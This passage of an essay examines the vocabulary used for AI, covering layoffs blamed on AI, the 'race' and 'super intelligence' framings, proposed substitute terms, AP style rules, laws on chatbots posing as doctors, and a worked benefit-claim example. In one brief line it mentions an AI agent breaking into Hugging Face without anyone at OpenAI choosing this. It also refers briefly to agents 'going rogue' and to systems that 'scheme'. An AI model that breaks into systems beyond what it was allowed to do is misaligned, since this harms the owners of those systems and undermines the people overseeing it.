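It is less clear that employers gain from calling AI a teammate or employee. In the survey by Wiles and colleagues, managers tended to be keen to adopt AI whether their leaders presented it as a teammate or a tool, but those whose leaders called it a tool did not show the same increase in worry about jobs. These are correlations, but an employer who wanted a calm and willing workforce would have more reason to say "tool". In the researchers' experiment, people at companies that had AI on the organizational chart also checked work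 less well when the AI was called an "employee".

Some of the benefit may go to middle managers instead. When the researchers asked one manager who was at fault if the AI made a mistake, he or she answered, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". The company still bears the loss, but nobody in the department is blamed for it.

"AI replaced these jobs" is the employers' most disputed sentence. Its subject is the machine, although a manager decided on the layoffs. Two 2025 cases show how uncertain the explanation can be:

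- **Amazon.** In October, the company told staff that it would cut about 14,000 corporate jobs, in a message that described AI as the most transformative technology since the internet. Two days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were not really driven by AI, "not right now at least", but by culture.
- **Klarna.** The Swedish payments company had said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people for customer service again, after its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that cutting costs had lowered quality.

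Investors may reward companies for attributing layoffs to AI. Block, Jack Dorsey's payments company, announced in February 2026 that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs and gave AI as the reason, and its share price jumped. Critics replied that Block had hired thousands of people during the pandemic and was now correcting that mistake. Admitting to overhiring would put the blame on management, while crediting AI makes the same layoffs sound like progress. People call it AI washing when a company blames AI for layoffs it would have made anyway. Sam Altman, whose company benefits when people believe that AI can do their jobs, said in the same month that some firms were doing this, and that some of the displacement was real.

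Employers attribute fewer layoffs to AI than the headlines suggest. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 1.2 million American job cuts in 2025, and employers cited AI for about 55,000 of them. Employers also seem to give different answers to different audiences. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that report mass layoffs whether automation was a cause, and by early 2026 none of the roughly 160 companies that had reported had ticked the box. A cautious lawyer might leave the box empty even if AI had played a part, because an official form carries legal risk and a speech to investors mostly doesn't. Still, it is odd that no company ticked the box when employers cite AI in press releases.

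Even when AI can do the work, the sentence leaves out a decision by management. If software lets a company's customer service staff handle twice as many calls, management could dismiss half the staff, shorten everyone's hours, or answer the phone faster.

### Governments

Governments prefer to describe AI development as a race. The Trump administration titled its 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". The metaphor implies that AI development has a finishing line and one winner, and that there is no reason to stop for safety inspections. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that in the same speech he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI.

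The United States and China do compete over AI, so the word "race" is partly accurate. But the competition may have no point at which one country wins. A country that is six months ahead in building models may be behind in using them in hospitals and factories, and an accident in the leading country could harm the others. Rival powers have also agreed on limits in other competitions, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear missiles. Runners do not normally agree to limit their speed, so people who hear "race" are less likely to think of such agreements.

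Trump's choice of "super intelligence" was unusually open. A few days before the speech, he asked his followers on social media to vote for "superior", "extreme" or "supreme" intelligence as a new name for AI. At the UN he used "super" instead and said that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". He has a point, since "artificial" can mean fake, as it does for flowers, though artificial light is real light. Reuters' *Trump says US will henceforth call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) quotes his promise to change all US documents and his hope that the rest of the world would follow.

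On 29 September he signed an order to that effect, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, it left the legal definitions of AI unchanged. In October the State Department told its staff to use the new term in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but to preserve legal language and historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). So the government changed the word in its public communications but kept the old one where a definition has legal consequences.

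The new name is also a claim about ability. Specialists generally use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. AI systems now surpass most mathematicians at proving theorems, but the order also applies to software that sorts an agency's mail. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts called the term more aspirational than accurate. Trump has said anyone who doesn't use the term is "the enemy", but some agencies were still saying "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

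It is hard to say whom the name will help. Philosophers and safety campaigners made "superintelligence" famous as a warning, and in October 2025 thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing it until there was scientific agreement that it could be safe. A president who tells the public that the country already has superintelligence could strengthen their case. Trump said in December that it might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". But the name could also weaken the campaign. If it applies to every program, a ban on superintelligence sounds as if it would cover even spam filters. There is no evidence that Trump intended that effect.

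Two governments renamed their AI testing bodies in 2025. In February, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on serious threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June, Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

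"Safety" is not a human term, but the renamings show how a government can use a name to signal whom it wants to please. The British change came three days after Britain and the United States both declined to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris, and critics suspected that Britain was trying to win favour with the United States. Both renamed bodies continued to test models for dangerous abilities. The British announcement openly stated its main decision, that bias was no longer a priority, so people who cared about bias knew what they had lost and could object. The American name is less informative, since "standards and innovation" could describe almost any policy.

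### Safety researchers and critics

People who warn about AI have interests too. Saying that a system "schemes" or "deceives" makes its behaviour sound more urgent than describing it as an error in an automatic test, and researchers who study urgent problems find it easier to attract funding, press coverage and ministers' attention. In an October 2025 essay, Jack Clark of Anthropic called AI a "real and mysterious creature", not a simple and predictable machine, and wrote that some people were spending a great deal of money to convince the public that it was just a tool. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, replied by accusing Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators, meaning that it wanted rules that would burden smaller competitors.

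Each man accused the other side of choosing its words for money. There is some evidence against Sacks's accusation, since Anthropic had supported a California safety law whose main duties fall on the largest developers, including Anthropic, and mostly spare start-ups. But a company can gain in other ways from describing its product as a mysterious creature. The description makes the product sound extremely powerful, and it implies that customers and governments should deal with a company that takes the danger seriously. Clark may also believe the description is accurate.

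Human words may not be what persuades people that AI is dangerous. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had one group of Americans read articles warning that AI could cause catastrophe. Their views shifted substantially, and afterwards they used more human terms to describe a chatbot. So fear of AI may lead people to use human words, as well as the other way round.

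Critics gain attention from the deflationary terms they prefer. Emily Bender helped to coin "stochastic parrot" in 2021, and she and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con* in 2025. A drier title would have sold fewer copies. Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* (2025) found that metaphors for chatbots came mainly from technology companies and enthusiasts at first, and later from scholars and teachers, who contributed terms such as "snake oil", "funhouse mirror" and "theft-tech". These later contributors don't sell AI, but the academics among them benefit when other people cite their metaphors.

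### "Just a tool"

Making Science Public reports that one critic describes "tool" as "perhaps the most insidious metaphor", because it hides its values behind a claim to be neutral. The word sounds more modest than human words for AI, but it can still serve a company in at least three ways.

It can direct blame towards the user, which a developer facing a lawsuit would welcome. It did so in the experiment about the computer's portrait.

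The word "tool" can reassure the public. When Altman testified before a U.S. Senate subcommittee in May 2023, a senator asked how AI would affect jobs. Altman answered that people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and that users have a great deal of control over it. He added that it was good at tasks, not whole jobs. By 2025, as Timaite and Castelle note, he was predicting that AI agents would join the workforce. Comparing the two statements isn't entirely fair, because the GPT-4 of 2023 mostly answered questions, while the agents of 2025 could carry out work. Altman also wasn't using "tool" to avoid all regulation, since at the same hearing he asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most powerful models.

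Calling AI systems tools can also dismiss concern for them, since nobody has duties to a hammer. If some AI systems could suffer, their developers might have to limit how they train, copy and delete them, which could be expensive. Some AI lab staff have disagreed with their employers' public language about this. In February 2022 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on Twitter that today's large neural networks might be "slightly conscious". Four months later the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google replied that the evidence did not support this and dismissed him in July.

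Most researchers thought Lemoine was wrong, so Google's denial was probably true as well as convenient. A company can also profit from the idea that its models might be conscious. Anthropic began a research programme on the welfare of its models in 2025, and later let some of them end abusive conversations. This could be a sensible precaution under uncertainty, but it also suggests to customers that the models are advanced enough that they might be conscious.

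In copyright disputes, an AI business might want to describe its system as both a brain and a tool. Making Science Public quotes Michiel Smit's explanation. If AI is like a brain, it can learn, so rightsholders can't object to training. If it is a mere tool, like a paintbrush or a camera, whoever uses it can claim copyright in what it makes. With both descriptions, the business pays nobody for its training material and its customers own the results. A judge could reasonably ask the business to choose one, although the two claims don't strictly conflict, since software could extract general patterns from books during training and still do only what its user directs afterwards.

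### The limits of asking who benefits

All these groups could gain from their words, but it is unclear whether they do. Besides the group that read the warnings, Hou and colleagues had 718 people read about language models or recommendation systems, in either human or plain wording. One human version described recommendation systems as "smart engines" that make predictions. The plain version called them algorithms "that companies use to make predictions", so it also mentioned the companies. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by their responsibility for various harms. They also gave their views on losing control of AI, on jobs and on safety testing. The wording made little or no difference to their answers. A company that wrote "smart engines" to escape blame would have gained almost nothing from people reading it once. Hou and colleagues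 leave open whether years of such reading would have an effect.

Benefiting from a description is also weak evidence of a motive for using it, because people choose their words for other reasons too. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found that people adopt ways of describing AI partly to cope. A new description can help them keep up with the news, explain their work to relatives and colleagues, decide who is responsible for harm, or weigh one goal against another. An engineer who tells her father that the model "learned" something may only want to explain her work quickly. This account is limited, though, because professionals may not mention, or notice, that a description benefits their employer.

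A description can serve someone's interests and still be true. A drug company profits from saying that its vaccine works, but we find out whether it does by looking at the trials. Terms like "reasoning", "agent" and "tool" should likewise be judged by evidence about the systems they describe. Sinha argues that metaphors for AI distort understanding and "derail legal and policy frameworks", and that both the panic and the hype depend on them. But if serving someone's interests were enough to discredit a description, it would also discredit Sinha's preferred vocabulary of text prediction, which suits people who want regulators to treat AI like other software.

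The question "who benefits?" often has two answers anyway, because opponents use the same word:

| Word | One use | An opposed use |
|---|---|---|
| "Race" | Trump: regulation would slow the country down | Catalini: competition makes laboratories neglect security |
| "Superintelligence" | Trump: a more accurate name for an amazing technology | Campaigners: something nobody should build yet |
| "Tool" | Altman: users are in control, and jobs are safer than they seem | Maynard: a machine has no rights, and people must answer for it |
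| "Reading" and "learning" | AI companies: people learn from books without a licence | Law professors in *Kadrey*: reading is what books are for, so Meta should pay |

Speakers who describe the same facts differently to different audiences give better evidence of a motive. If an employer attributes layoffs to AI when speaking to shareholders and to something else on a government form, the audience is affecting its explanation. The evidence is weaker for Amazon, because Jassy corrected the impression himself within days, in front of investors who might have preferred the original. Altman's use of both "tool" and "workforce" is unclear evidence, because the technology changed between the two remarks. A clearer case would be a company that described the same agent as a colleague in its advertisements and as a mere program when defending a lawsuit over that agent's mistake.

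## What happens when people try to change the words?

Critics who think that companies chose the vocabulary of AI can stop using it. On 17 March 2022 the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown University's law school gave up the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". Its director, Emily Tucker, argued in *Artifice and Intelligence* (2022) that the three terms take the place of careful descriptions that would let an ordinary person understand a technology. She cited FrameWorks Institute interviews in which people wanted predictive algorithms to have "good data" but did not seem to realise that somebody had constructed the algorithms. They thought of the predictions as a kind of divination.

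The centre adopted four rules:

1. Be as specific as possible about the technology. Instead of writing that face recognition uses artificial intelligence, the centre might write that companies train algorithms on massive data sets to match pictures of faces.
2. Admit what you don't know, and explain who is keeping it from you. If employers use software that supposedly labels workers' emotions, the centre would add that the sellers treat the method as a trade secret.
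3. Name the companies. "States use AI to verify the identities of people applying for unemployment benefits" becomes a sentence about states hiring ID.me, which uses Amazon's face-matching algorithm.
4. Attribute agency to the people who build and use the technology, never to the technology itself. "Machine training", for example, sounds like something a person does with a machine, while "machine learning" sounds like something the machine does alone.

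The second rule may be the most useful, because no substitute for "AI" could have the same effect. A reader who hears about the trade secret knows that a company could publish its method and has chosen not to. The fourth rule's example is odd, since people also train apprentices and athletes, which makes "training" as human a term as "learning". But "training" implies a trainer, so it reminds readers that people are involved.

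Tucker's fourth rule, never to attribute an action to software, is too strict to apply generally to AI agents. She wrote it when most of the software she worried about did one narrow job. Nobody at OpenAI chose to break into Hugging Face, but a writer who followed the rule would have to imply that somebody did.

One of Tucker's premises also no longer holds. She saw no sign that computers were close to passing for people in conversation, which Turing had predicted they would do. Three years later, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that when they instructed GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, people in five-minute tests took it for the human 73% of the time. The first three rules don't depend on that premise, because a company is just as responsible for a machine that can pass as a person.

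The field did not follow Georgetown in dropping "AI". Four years later, Brookings still used the term throughout, but it gave lawmakers nearly the same advice as the centre's example about unemployment benefits. It told them to replace "AI verifies identity" with a statement of which contractor uses which face-matching algorithm, who trained it and what thresholds apply.

Other people have tried to rename the field instead. In an IAI essay, the philosopher David Gunkel mentions the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who recommended "applied statistics" because it is less sexy, and Emily Bender, who has encouraged the use of SALAMI. The Italian technologist Stefano Quintarelli made up that acronym from "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences". It makes the technology hard to fear or love, but the full name still contains "learning" and "inferences". "Applied statistics"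 has a different drawback, because a ministry that said it was buying applied statistics to sort asylum claims would probably face fewer questions than one that said it was buying AI.

### A list of substitutes

In January 2026 Bender and Inie called for more accurate wording in science, journalism and everyday speech. The next day Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, made a similar appeal on behalf of EPIC, an American privacy organisation. They argued that human terms let big technology companies control the debate about regulation.

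Bender and Inie also did the harder job of proposing replacements. They worked these out in a paper with P. Zukerman in the journal *First Monday*, which expands the four kinds of human term in Inie's earlier study to eight. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing "AI*, lists them. The new kinds include emotion ("the model struggles"), names and pronouns, and comparisons with human roles, so "assistant" now has a place of its own. In June Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, published a list for general use. Some of their substitutes work better than others:

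| Usual wording | Their substitute | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| "speech recognition" | "automatic transcription" | Very little, and most people already understand it |
| "artificial intelligence" | "probabilistic automation" | The new term also fits a slot machine |
| "hallucination" | "undesirable output" | The new term also covers insults and leaked passwords |
| "the model shows bias" | "the model reflects bias" | The bias now seems to come from somewhere else |
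| "ChatGPT assisted students" | "the students used ChatGPT" | The students are in charge, and it is unclear whether they got any help |
| "AI agent" | "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" | The description now includes a warning |

"Reflects bias" is meant to avoid suggesting that a model has prejudices. But it also suggests that the bias comes from somewhere else, so a developer accused of selling a biased hiring program could use the phrase to deflect blame, even though the developer picked the training data and decided how much to test the program before selling it. "The students used ChatGPT" has a similar effect to "tool", because it names the user and leaves out OpenAI. That is fair if the question is whether a student cheated, but less fair if ChatGPT gave the student dangerous advice.

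The substitute for "AI agent" may be inaccurate. If a company had an employee approve everything its agent did, the employee would be verifying the agent's work, and it would still be an agent. Bender and Inie don't present the phrase as neutral. They like it partly because it gives a "suitably gross acronym", and they have asked readers for better ideas. Like "killer robot", the phrase is too openly hostile to hide a political proposal.

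They also admit that their wording may feel clunky, but see an advantage in having to stop and think about what a system does. In January Bender and Inie had argued that wording that seems odd now can become ordinary if enough people keep using it. They have persuaded some people. Glessmer, who works on university teaching, resolved to say "AI products" instead of "AI tools", as a reminder that companies sell them for profit. The advice she was following allows "tools", but "products" is arguably better for that reason.

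In *Désanthropomorphiser l'IA*, Guillaud (2026) translated part of the list into French and found the proposal stimulating but not so simple to put into practice. Meanwhile, companies still name products after human abilities, and anyone who writes about a product more or less has to use its name. In the column *I Am Begging AI Companies to Stop Naming Features After Human Processes*, a technology writer objected to "dreaming", a feature Anthropic announced for its agents that goes through what they have stored and tidies it between sessions. "Filing" would also have been a human term, but it would not have prompted a column.

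It is unclear how much the substitutes would help if people adopted them. Critics hope that plainer wording will discourage misplaced trust, but in the experiment with sixteen invented products, describing the products in human terms did not raise trust overall.

### "Confabulation"

The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes technical standards and guidance, tried to replace just one word, "hallucination." Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists "confabulation" among the risks of generative AI and defines it as confidently stated but false content that may mislead users. The definition also covers output that departs from the user's instructions or contradicts the system's earlier output. In a footnote, NIST reports the objection that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software.

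The same objection applies to "confabulation", a term that psychiatrists and neurologists use for patients who fill gaps in their memory with invented events and believe them. It is a better comparison than "hallucination", because the patient produces a plausible story and doesn't see things that aren't there. But it still describes a person with an illness. Readers who know the medical meaning could find it even more human than "hallucination", and others will have to look it up. NIST itself had to explain that people commonly call these errors hallucinations.

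NIST's explanation of confabulation is more useful than the term. NIST calls the errors "a natural result of the way generative models are designed", which directs attention to the designers, though "natural" makes the errors seem less avoidable than they are. NIST also describes what could go wrong, such as a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong treatment, and a hospital could act on that description whatever the problem was called.

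The alternative term has not displaced "hallucination." Kalai and colleagues used "hallucinations" in the title of their 2026 *Nature* paper on false statements.

### The Associated Press

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, can influence far more writers because many newspapers follow its stylebook. It has been more cautious about banning words than its critics wanted. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) describes a new entry for "AI agent" in the May 2026 edition. AP accepts the term for systems designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution, but advises writers to explain what the system is for. It was stricter about "vibe coding", slang for programming with AI tools, and wants writers to use the term only in quotations.

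In August a Bluesky user asked AP to ban "hallucinate", calling it an "inaccurate, industry-friendly term". According to PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026), AP did not seem ready to change its position but was open to discussing it.

Then, on 23 September, AP posted a much more sweeping statement: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." It told writers to avoid language that gives them human characteristics. Landymore (2026), in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*, collected the objections:

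- Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make such confident pronouncements about metaphysics.
- Dean Ball of OpenAI argued that a definition of "think" must be flawed if it excludes something that can solve Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics.
- Henry Shevlin, now at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review had described Optimus Prime, a robot in the *Transformers* films, as mourning and loving. People often use such words without meaning them literally, he wrote.

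All three work for companies that sell AI, but their arguments still need answers. Shevlin's is the easiest to answer. Readers of a *Transformers* review know the robot is a film character, but people who read that a benefits office's computer "understands" their case may not know which sense the reporter means. Ball's is harder, because AP treated four verbs as if all were acceptable or none were, and a proof is relevant to "think" but not to "feel".

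Columbia Journalism Review reports that AP asked journalists to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. Reporters could do that whether or not they believe that AI thinks, and their readers would learn more than from a change of verb. It also takes more reporting. Navaroli, the Review's columnist, suggested asking colleagues with degrees in statistics or computer science for help, but a small local newspaper may not have any. A month after the warning, she had lost count of the stories about AI agents "going rogue".

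### Writing laws without "the AI decides"

Unlike a style guide, which journalists can ignore, the wording of a statute can bind a court. Brookings advises lawmakers to describe what software does with verbs such as "detect", "classify", "score" and "rank", and to reserve "decide" for when a person or institution takes an action with legal or material effects. The law should also state who sets the system's purpose and thresholds and who determines how its output affects people. A government buying software should be equally precise, specifying the kind of images, the required accuracy and the errors it will tolerate instead of asking for a system that can "see an apple".

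This advice would help with the problem of the missing bank employee. If only people and institutions can decide, then a bank that sends automatic refusals has decided to refuse those customers, even if nobody there has read their applications. Brookings was careful to include institutions. If a law reserved "decide" for people alone, a bank could argue that no person had decided anything and that rules about decisions therefore did not apply to it.

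The recommended verbs can also mislead. "Detect" implies that the thing was there, so "the software detected fraud" implies that somebody committed it. "The software gave the claim a high fraud score" reports the result without accusing anyone.

### Who may call a chatbot a doctor?

Some governments now regulate the words themselves. California already prohibited people without a licence from using certain terms and letters, such as "M.D.", to imply they had one. But when a chatbot introduced itself as a doctor, it was unclear who, if anyone, had broken the rule. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), the bill clarified that the rules apply to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its advertising or functions. It became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the state Board of Psychology's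 *Legislative Advisory*.

Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, and the boards that license health workers can enforce the ban. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) summarised the law differently, as a ban on AI systems misrepresenting "themselves" as licensed professionals. This wording makes the AI system the offender, and the quotation marks around the pronoun are in the original. The board planned to publicise the law in its newsletter and to work with another state department on an enforcement code.

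The law names the companies responsible, as Brookings would like, but it covers only some of the words that could give a patient false confidence. Its general ban covers terms implying that a licensed human is providing the care. According to *AI in Healthcare Faces New Guardrails Under California's AB 489*, a law firm's article, the law also restricts advertising phrases such as "doctor-level". That restriction is less certain, because a company could argue that by using the phrase it has admitted there is no doctor. A company can also avoid the protected titles and sell a "wellness companion" that gives the same advice.

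A health workers' union and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the law. Their members have an interest in keeping professional titles scarce. In this case, that interest aligns with patients' interest in knowing whether they are talking to a doctor.

Other governments have drawn the line in different places:

- Oregon's House Bill 2748, also from 2025, bars nonhuman entities, including AI agents, from using titles such as "registered nurse".
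- Illinois went beyond titles in August 2025. A company there may not offer therapy through AI, whatever it calls the product, and a licensed therapist may use AI for support such as paperwork but may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself. Fines can reach $10,000 for each violation. The law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, so a company may still gain from choosing its words carefully.
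- China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. Providers would have to make clear to users that they were dealing with an AI and not a person, and prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

The Chinese draft regulates what users experience, and some critics would go further. Guillaud suggests that if people can't change how they talk about chatbots, they could ask companies to change how chatbots talk, starting with the word "I". He cites the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who calls the pronoun a deception and thinks a chatbot should be more like a map application, which gives directions without asking about the purpose of the trip. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, disagrees. She points out that a wrench never tells anyone not to build something, and she wants a system that can object to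 a dangerous request.

Both proposals would be hard to carry out completely. In *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note that all language is fundamentally human. A chatbot that never writes "I" can still apologise by writing "Sorry, that isn't possible". They also warn that attempts to define what sounds human can dehumanise some people. For example, if warmth and fluency are the marks of a human writer, somebody who writes stiffly in a second language sounds like a machine.

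### What the new words cost

The most obvious drawback is length. "AI agent" has four syllables and "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" has sixteen, which matters in headlines and conversation. People tend to shorten long terms, and the abbreviation "PUSM" would soon be as opaque as "AI".

New wording can also lose information. Freire and colleagues give an example of the language that Melanie Mitchell's criticism calls for. Instead of "the AI system knows the answer", one could write that its output contains the answer, which avoids claiming that the system understands anything. However, a search engine's output can also contain the right answer, even if it is buried in the results. When people say that a chatbot knows the capital of Australia, they usually expect it to give the same answer if they ask in Spanish, or ask which city an Australian embassy reports to. Saying that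 the output contains "Canberra" gives no reason to expect this consistency.

Goedecke's argument also applies to "goal", which Bender and Inie would replace with "success condition". The word "goal" helps people anticipate what an agent will do when its first plan fails.

Replacements can bring back the assumption they were supposed to remove. Freire and colleagues discuss "digital twin", a common name for a system that imitates a particular person. Voinea and colleagues proposed "AI Simulation of an Individual Mind" instead, which makes it clearer that the system is an imitation but includes the word "mind". *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* prefers "crunching numbers" because it emphasises that the process is mechanical, but calls this "another metaphor" too.

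A plain word can also take on the glamour of the word it replaced. For years many researchers called their work "machine learning" and avoided "AI", which had a reputation for broken promises. Tucker quotes the technology critic Meredith Whittaker on how companies rebranded machine learning as AI after a 2012 breakthrough in image labelling. By 2022 the two terms were so closely linked that Georgetown gave up both.

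Sometimes a word loses its human associations instead. Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" usually meant a person who did calculations for a living, but now it means a machine. Long use changed what people expect from the word, as it did with "memory", and may eventually do the same for "agent".

### "The AI rejected her benefit claim"

The different kinds of advice are easier to compare when applied to a single sentence, such as "The AI rejected her benefit claim". Suppose a state's employment agency asks everybody who claims unemployment benefit online to upload a selfie and a picture of their driving licence. Face-matching software rented from Tallis ID, an invented company, scores each pair of pictures from 0 to 100 for similarity, and the agency has set the pass mark at 90. One woman's licence photo is nine years old, and her pictures score 87. The software closes her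 claim and emails her a refusal, and nobody at the agency sees it.

The software compared the pictures and closed the claim. Tallis ID built the software and may have recommended a pass mark. The agency chose the mark and arranged for refusals to go out unchecked.

The agency had alternatives. It could have offered a video call to anyone who scored below 90, or paid the claim while it checked. It could also have set the pass mark at 85. Suppose that it receives 100,000 claims a year, 2,000 of them from impostors, and that each successful claim is worth $5,000:

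| | Pass mark 90 | Pass mark 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Impostors refused | 1,900 | 1,800 |
| Genuine claimants refused | 2,940 | 980 |

The higher mark stops 100 more impostors from getting $500,000 a year. It also denies $9.8 million to 1,960 more people who are entitled to it, unless they manage to appeal. Both amounts look like savings in the agency's accounts, but the woman bears part of the cost of the second.

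"AI" here means face matching, and "rejected" means that a score fell below 90. The software did not assess whether she had lost her job, though most readers would assume that a system had examined her case and found that she did not qualify.

Other wordings would give different impressions. "The AI flagged her claim" would lead people to expect somebody to look at it. "A glitch" would suggest an accident, although the software did what the agency had set it up to do. "She failed identity verification" applies no human term to the machine, and officials would probably find it the most natural wording, but it puts the failure on her.

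The first rewriting uses mechanical terms:

> A face-matching program scored her two photographs at 87, three points below its pass mark, and closed her benefit claim.

The second keeps the human verb and names the agency and the vendor:

> The state employment agency let an AI from Tallis ID reject her benefit claim, and no member of staff looked at it.

They bring different choices into view:

| What people chose | Original | Mechanical version | Version with the agency and vendor |
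|---|---|---|---|
| To refuse people because of a photograph | No | Yes | No |
| To set a pass mark | No | Yes, but not who set it | No |
| To use this company's software | No | No | Yes |
| To send refusals without a human check | No | No | Yes |
| To accept 2,940 wrong refusals a year | No | No | No |

The mechanical version describes the software more accurately, but "its pass mark" makes the number sound like part of the machine. The other version leaves "AI" and "reject" as vague as they were, and a reader could still believe that the system had studied her work history, but a journalist would know whom to contact.

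One sentence can combine the two: "The state employment agency refused her benefit claim because Tallis ID's face-matching program scored her photographs at 87, below the agency's pass mark of 90, and no member of staff checked." It is more than five times as long as the original and contains no human term for the software. Adding "the AI decided that her photographs did not match" would hide very little, because the sentence would still include the agency, the pass mark and the missing check.

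The last row of the table needs its own sentence, and someone would have to find the figure before writing it. A journalist following AP's advice to report how well a system works would look for that figure. Under Georgetown's second rule, a journalist who could not get it would report that the agency or company had refused to provide it.

Which version is better also depends on the reader. A legislator deciding whether to renew the contract would learn more from the second. The first would be more useful to the woman, because she could work out from it that a newer photograph might be enough to get her the money.
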